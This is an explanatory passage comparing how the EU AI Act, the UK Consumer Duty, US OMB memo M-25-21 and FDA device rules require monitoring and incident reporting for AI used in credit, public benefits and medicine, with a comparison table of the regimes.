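The EU AI Act (2024) classes most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The high-risk class also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. The main duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, so a bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both.

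Article 72 requires a provider to have a written monitoring plan and to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider must use this data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For systems that keep learning, the requirements include reducing the risk of feedback loops. The Act also allows providers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias. This could give a lender better information than guessing ethnicity from surnames and addresses.

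A deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a serious risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet some of these duties through the internal controls that EU financial law already requires.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption to critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must normally report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death.

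For lending, the part about fundamental rights matters most. EU law bans indirect discrimination by race or ethnic origin in services, so refusing 60 creditworthy people from one ethnic group could be a reportable incident, even if nobody intended it. Refusing 60 creditworthy people who shared no protected characteristic would be just as wrong but probably not reportable. The deadline also depends on awareness of the incident, so a lender that never compares outcomes across groups might break its monitoring duty for years without having an incident to report.

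The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties for systems such as credit models to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Many models already in use on that date will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption is awkward because a model that has stayed the same for years may be the one that most needs checking.

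### The UK's focus on customers

The UK has no equivalent of Article 72. Its main protection for borrowers is the Consumer Duty, a set of binding rules that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced in 2023. The duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor regularly whether they do. Firms must check whether any group of customers gets worse outcomes than others, and their boards must review a report at least once a year. A firm that finds it has caused harm must take appropriate action, which can include compensation.

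The duty starts from customers' outcomes rather than the model's performance, so a lender has to look for borrowers who repay by falling behind on rent, even if its default predictions are accurate. Outcomes are harder to measure for refused applicants, because the monitoring rule concerns what customers experience from a firm's products, communications and support.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026, updated 1 December 2026) adds examples of good practice and areas for improvement. They come from the FCA's supervision of firms, its discussions with the industry, and programmes such as AI Live Testing, in which firms try out AI in real markets with the regulator's support. The examples can help a firm decide how to meet the Consumer Duty, but they don't replace the Duty's rules. Firms that volunteer for such a programme may be better prepared than most, so their practices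 may not be typical.

### Federal agencies and medical devices

US federal agencies have stricter instructions than private lenders. Memorandum M-25-21 (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must monitor these systems for poor performance, adverse effects, and changes in their data or setting. They must also provide human review and a way to appeal where appropriate. An agency that can't meet the minimum requirements must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memo doesn't bind state agencies, so it wouldn't have covered MiDAS.

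For medical AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies heavily on its general rules for medical devices. A manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. It must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. These rules work best for visible failures. If a sepsis model gradually misses more patients, doctors may blame the infection rather than the software.

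The FDA can approve a plan for future updates to a model, including how the manufacturer will test them. But drift can make a model worse even without an update, and in September 2025 the agency was still asking for public comments on how to detect this in practice. Some hospital software also falls outside the agency's definition of a medical device.

### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who monitors | What counts as harm | Who finds out | If nobody looks |
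|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance | Mainly banks above $30 billion | "Adverse financial consequences" | Bank managers, and examiners who ask | No penalty under the guidance itself |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Providers, with help from deployers | Failure to meet the Act's requirements, and serious incidents | National authorities, for serious incidents | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
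| UK Consumer Duty | Financial firms with retail customers | Poor outcomes for customers or groups of them | The board, and the FCA for significant problems | FCA fines or orders to compensate |
| OMB M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Poor performance and adverse effects on people | Agency officials and OMB | The agency must stop using the system or get a waiver |
| FDA device rules | Manufacturers, and hospitals for some events | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | The FDA | Penalties for unreported events, but drift may go unnoticed |

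The penalties in the last column are maximums, and regulators first have to discover that a firm failed to monitor. They can fairly easily spot a missing plan or board report, but they will find it much harder to tell whether a lender with neat monthly reports has compared the right groups.

The people affected may also never find out. In the EU, the lender would have to report the 60 refusals to an authority if they were a serious incident, but Article 73 doesn't require it to tell the applicants. The UK's duty to put harm right comes closer to requiring this, because a lender can hardly compensate people without contacting them.
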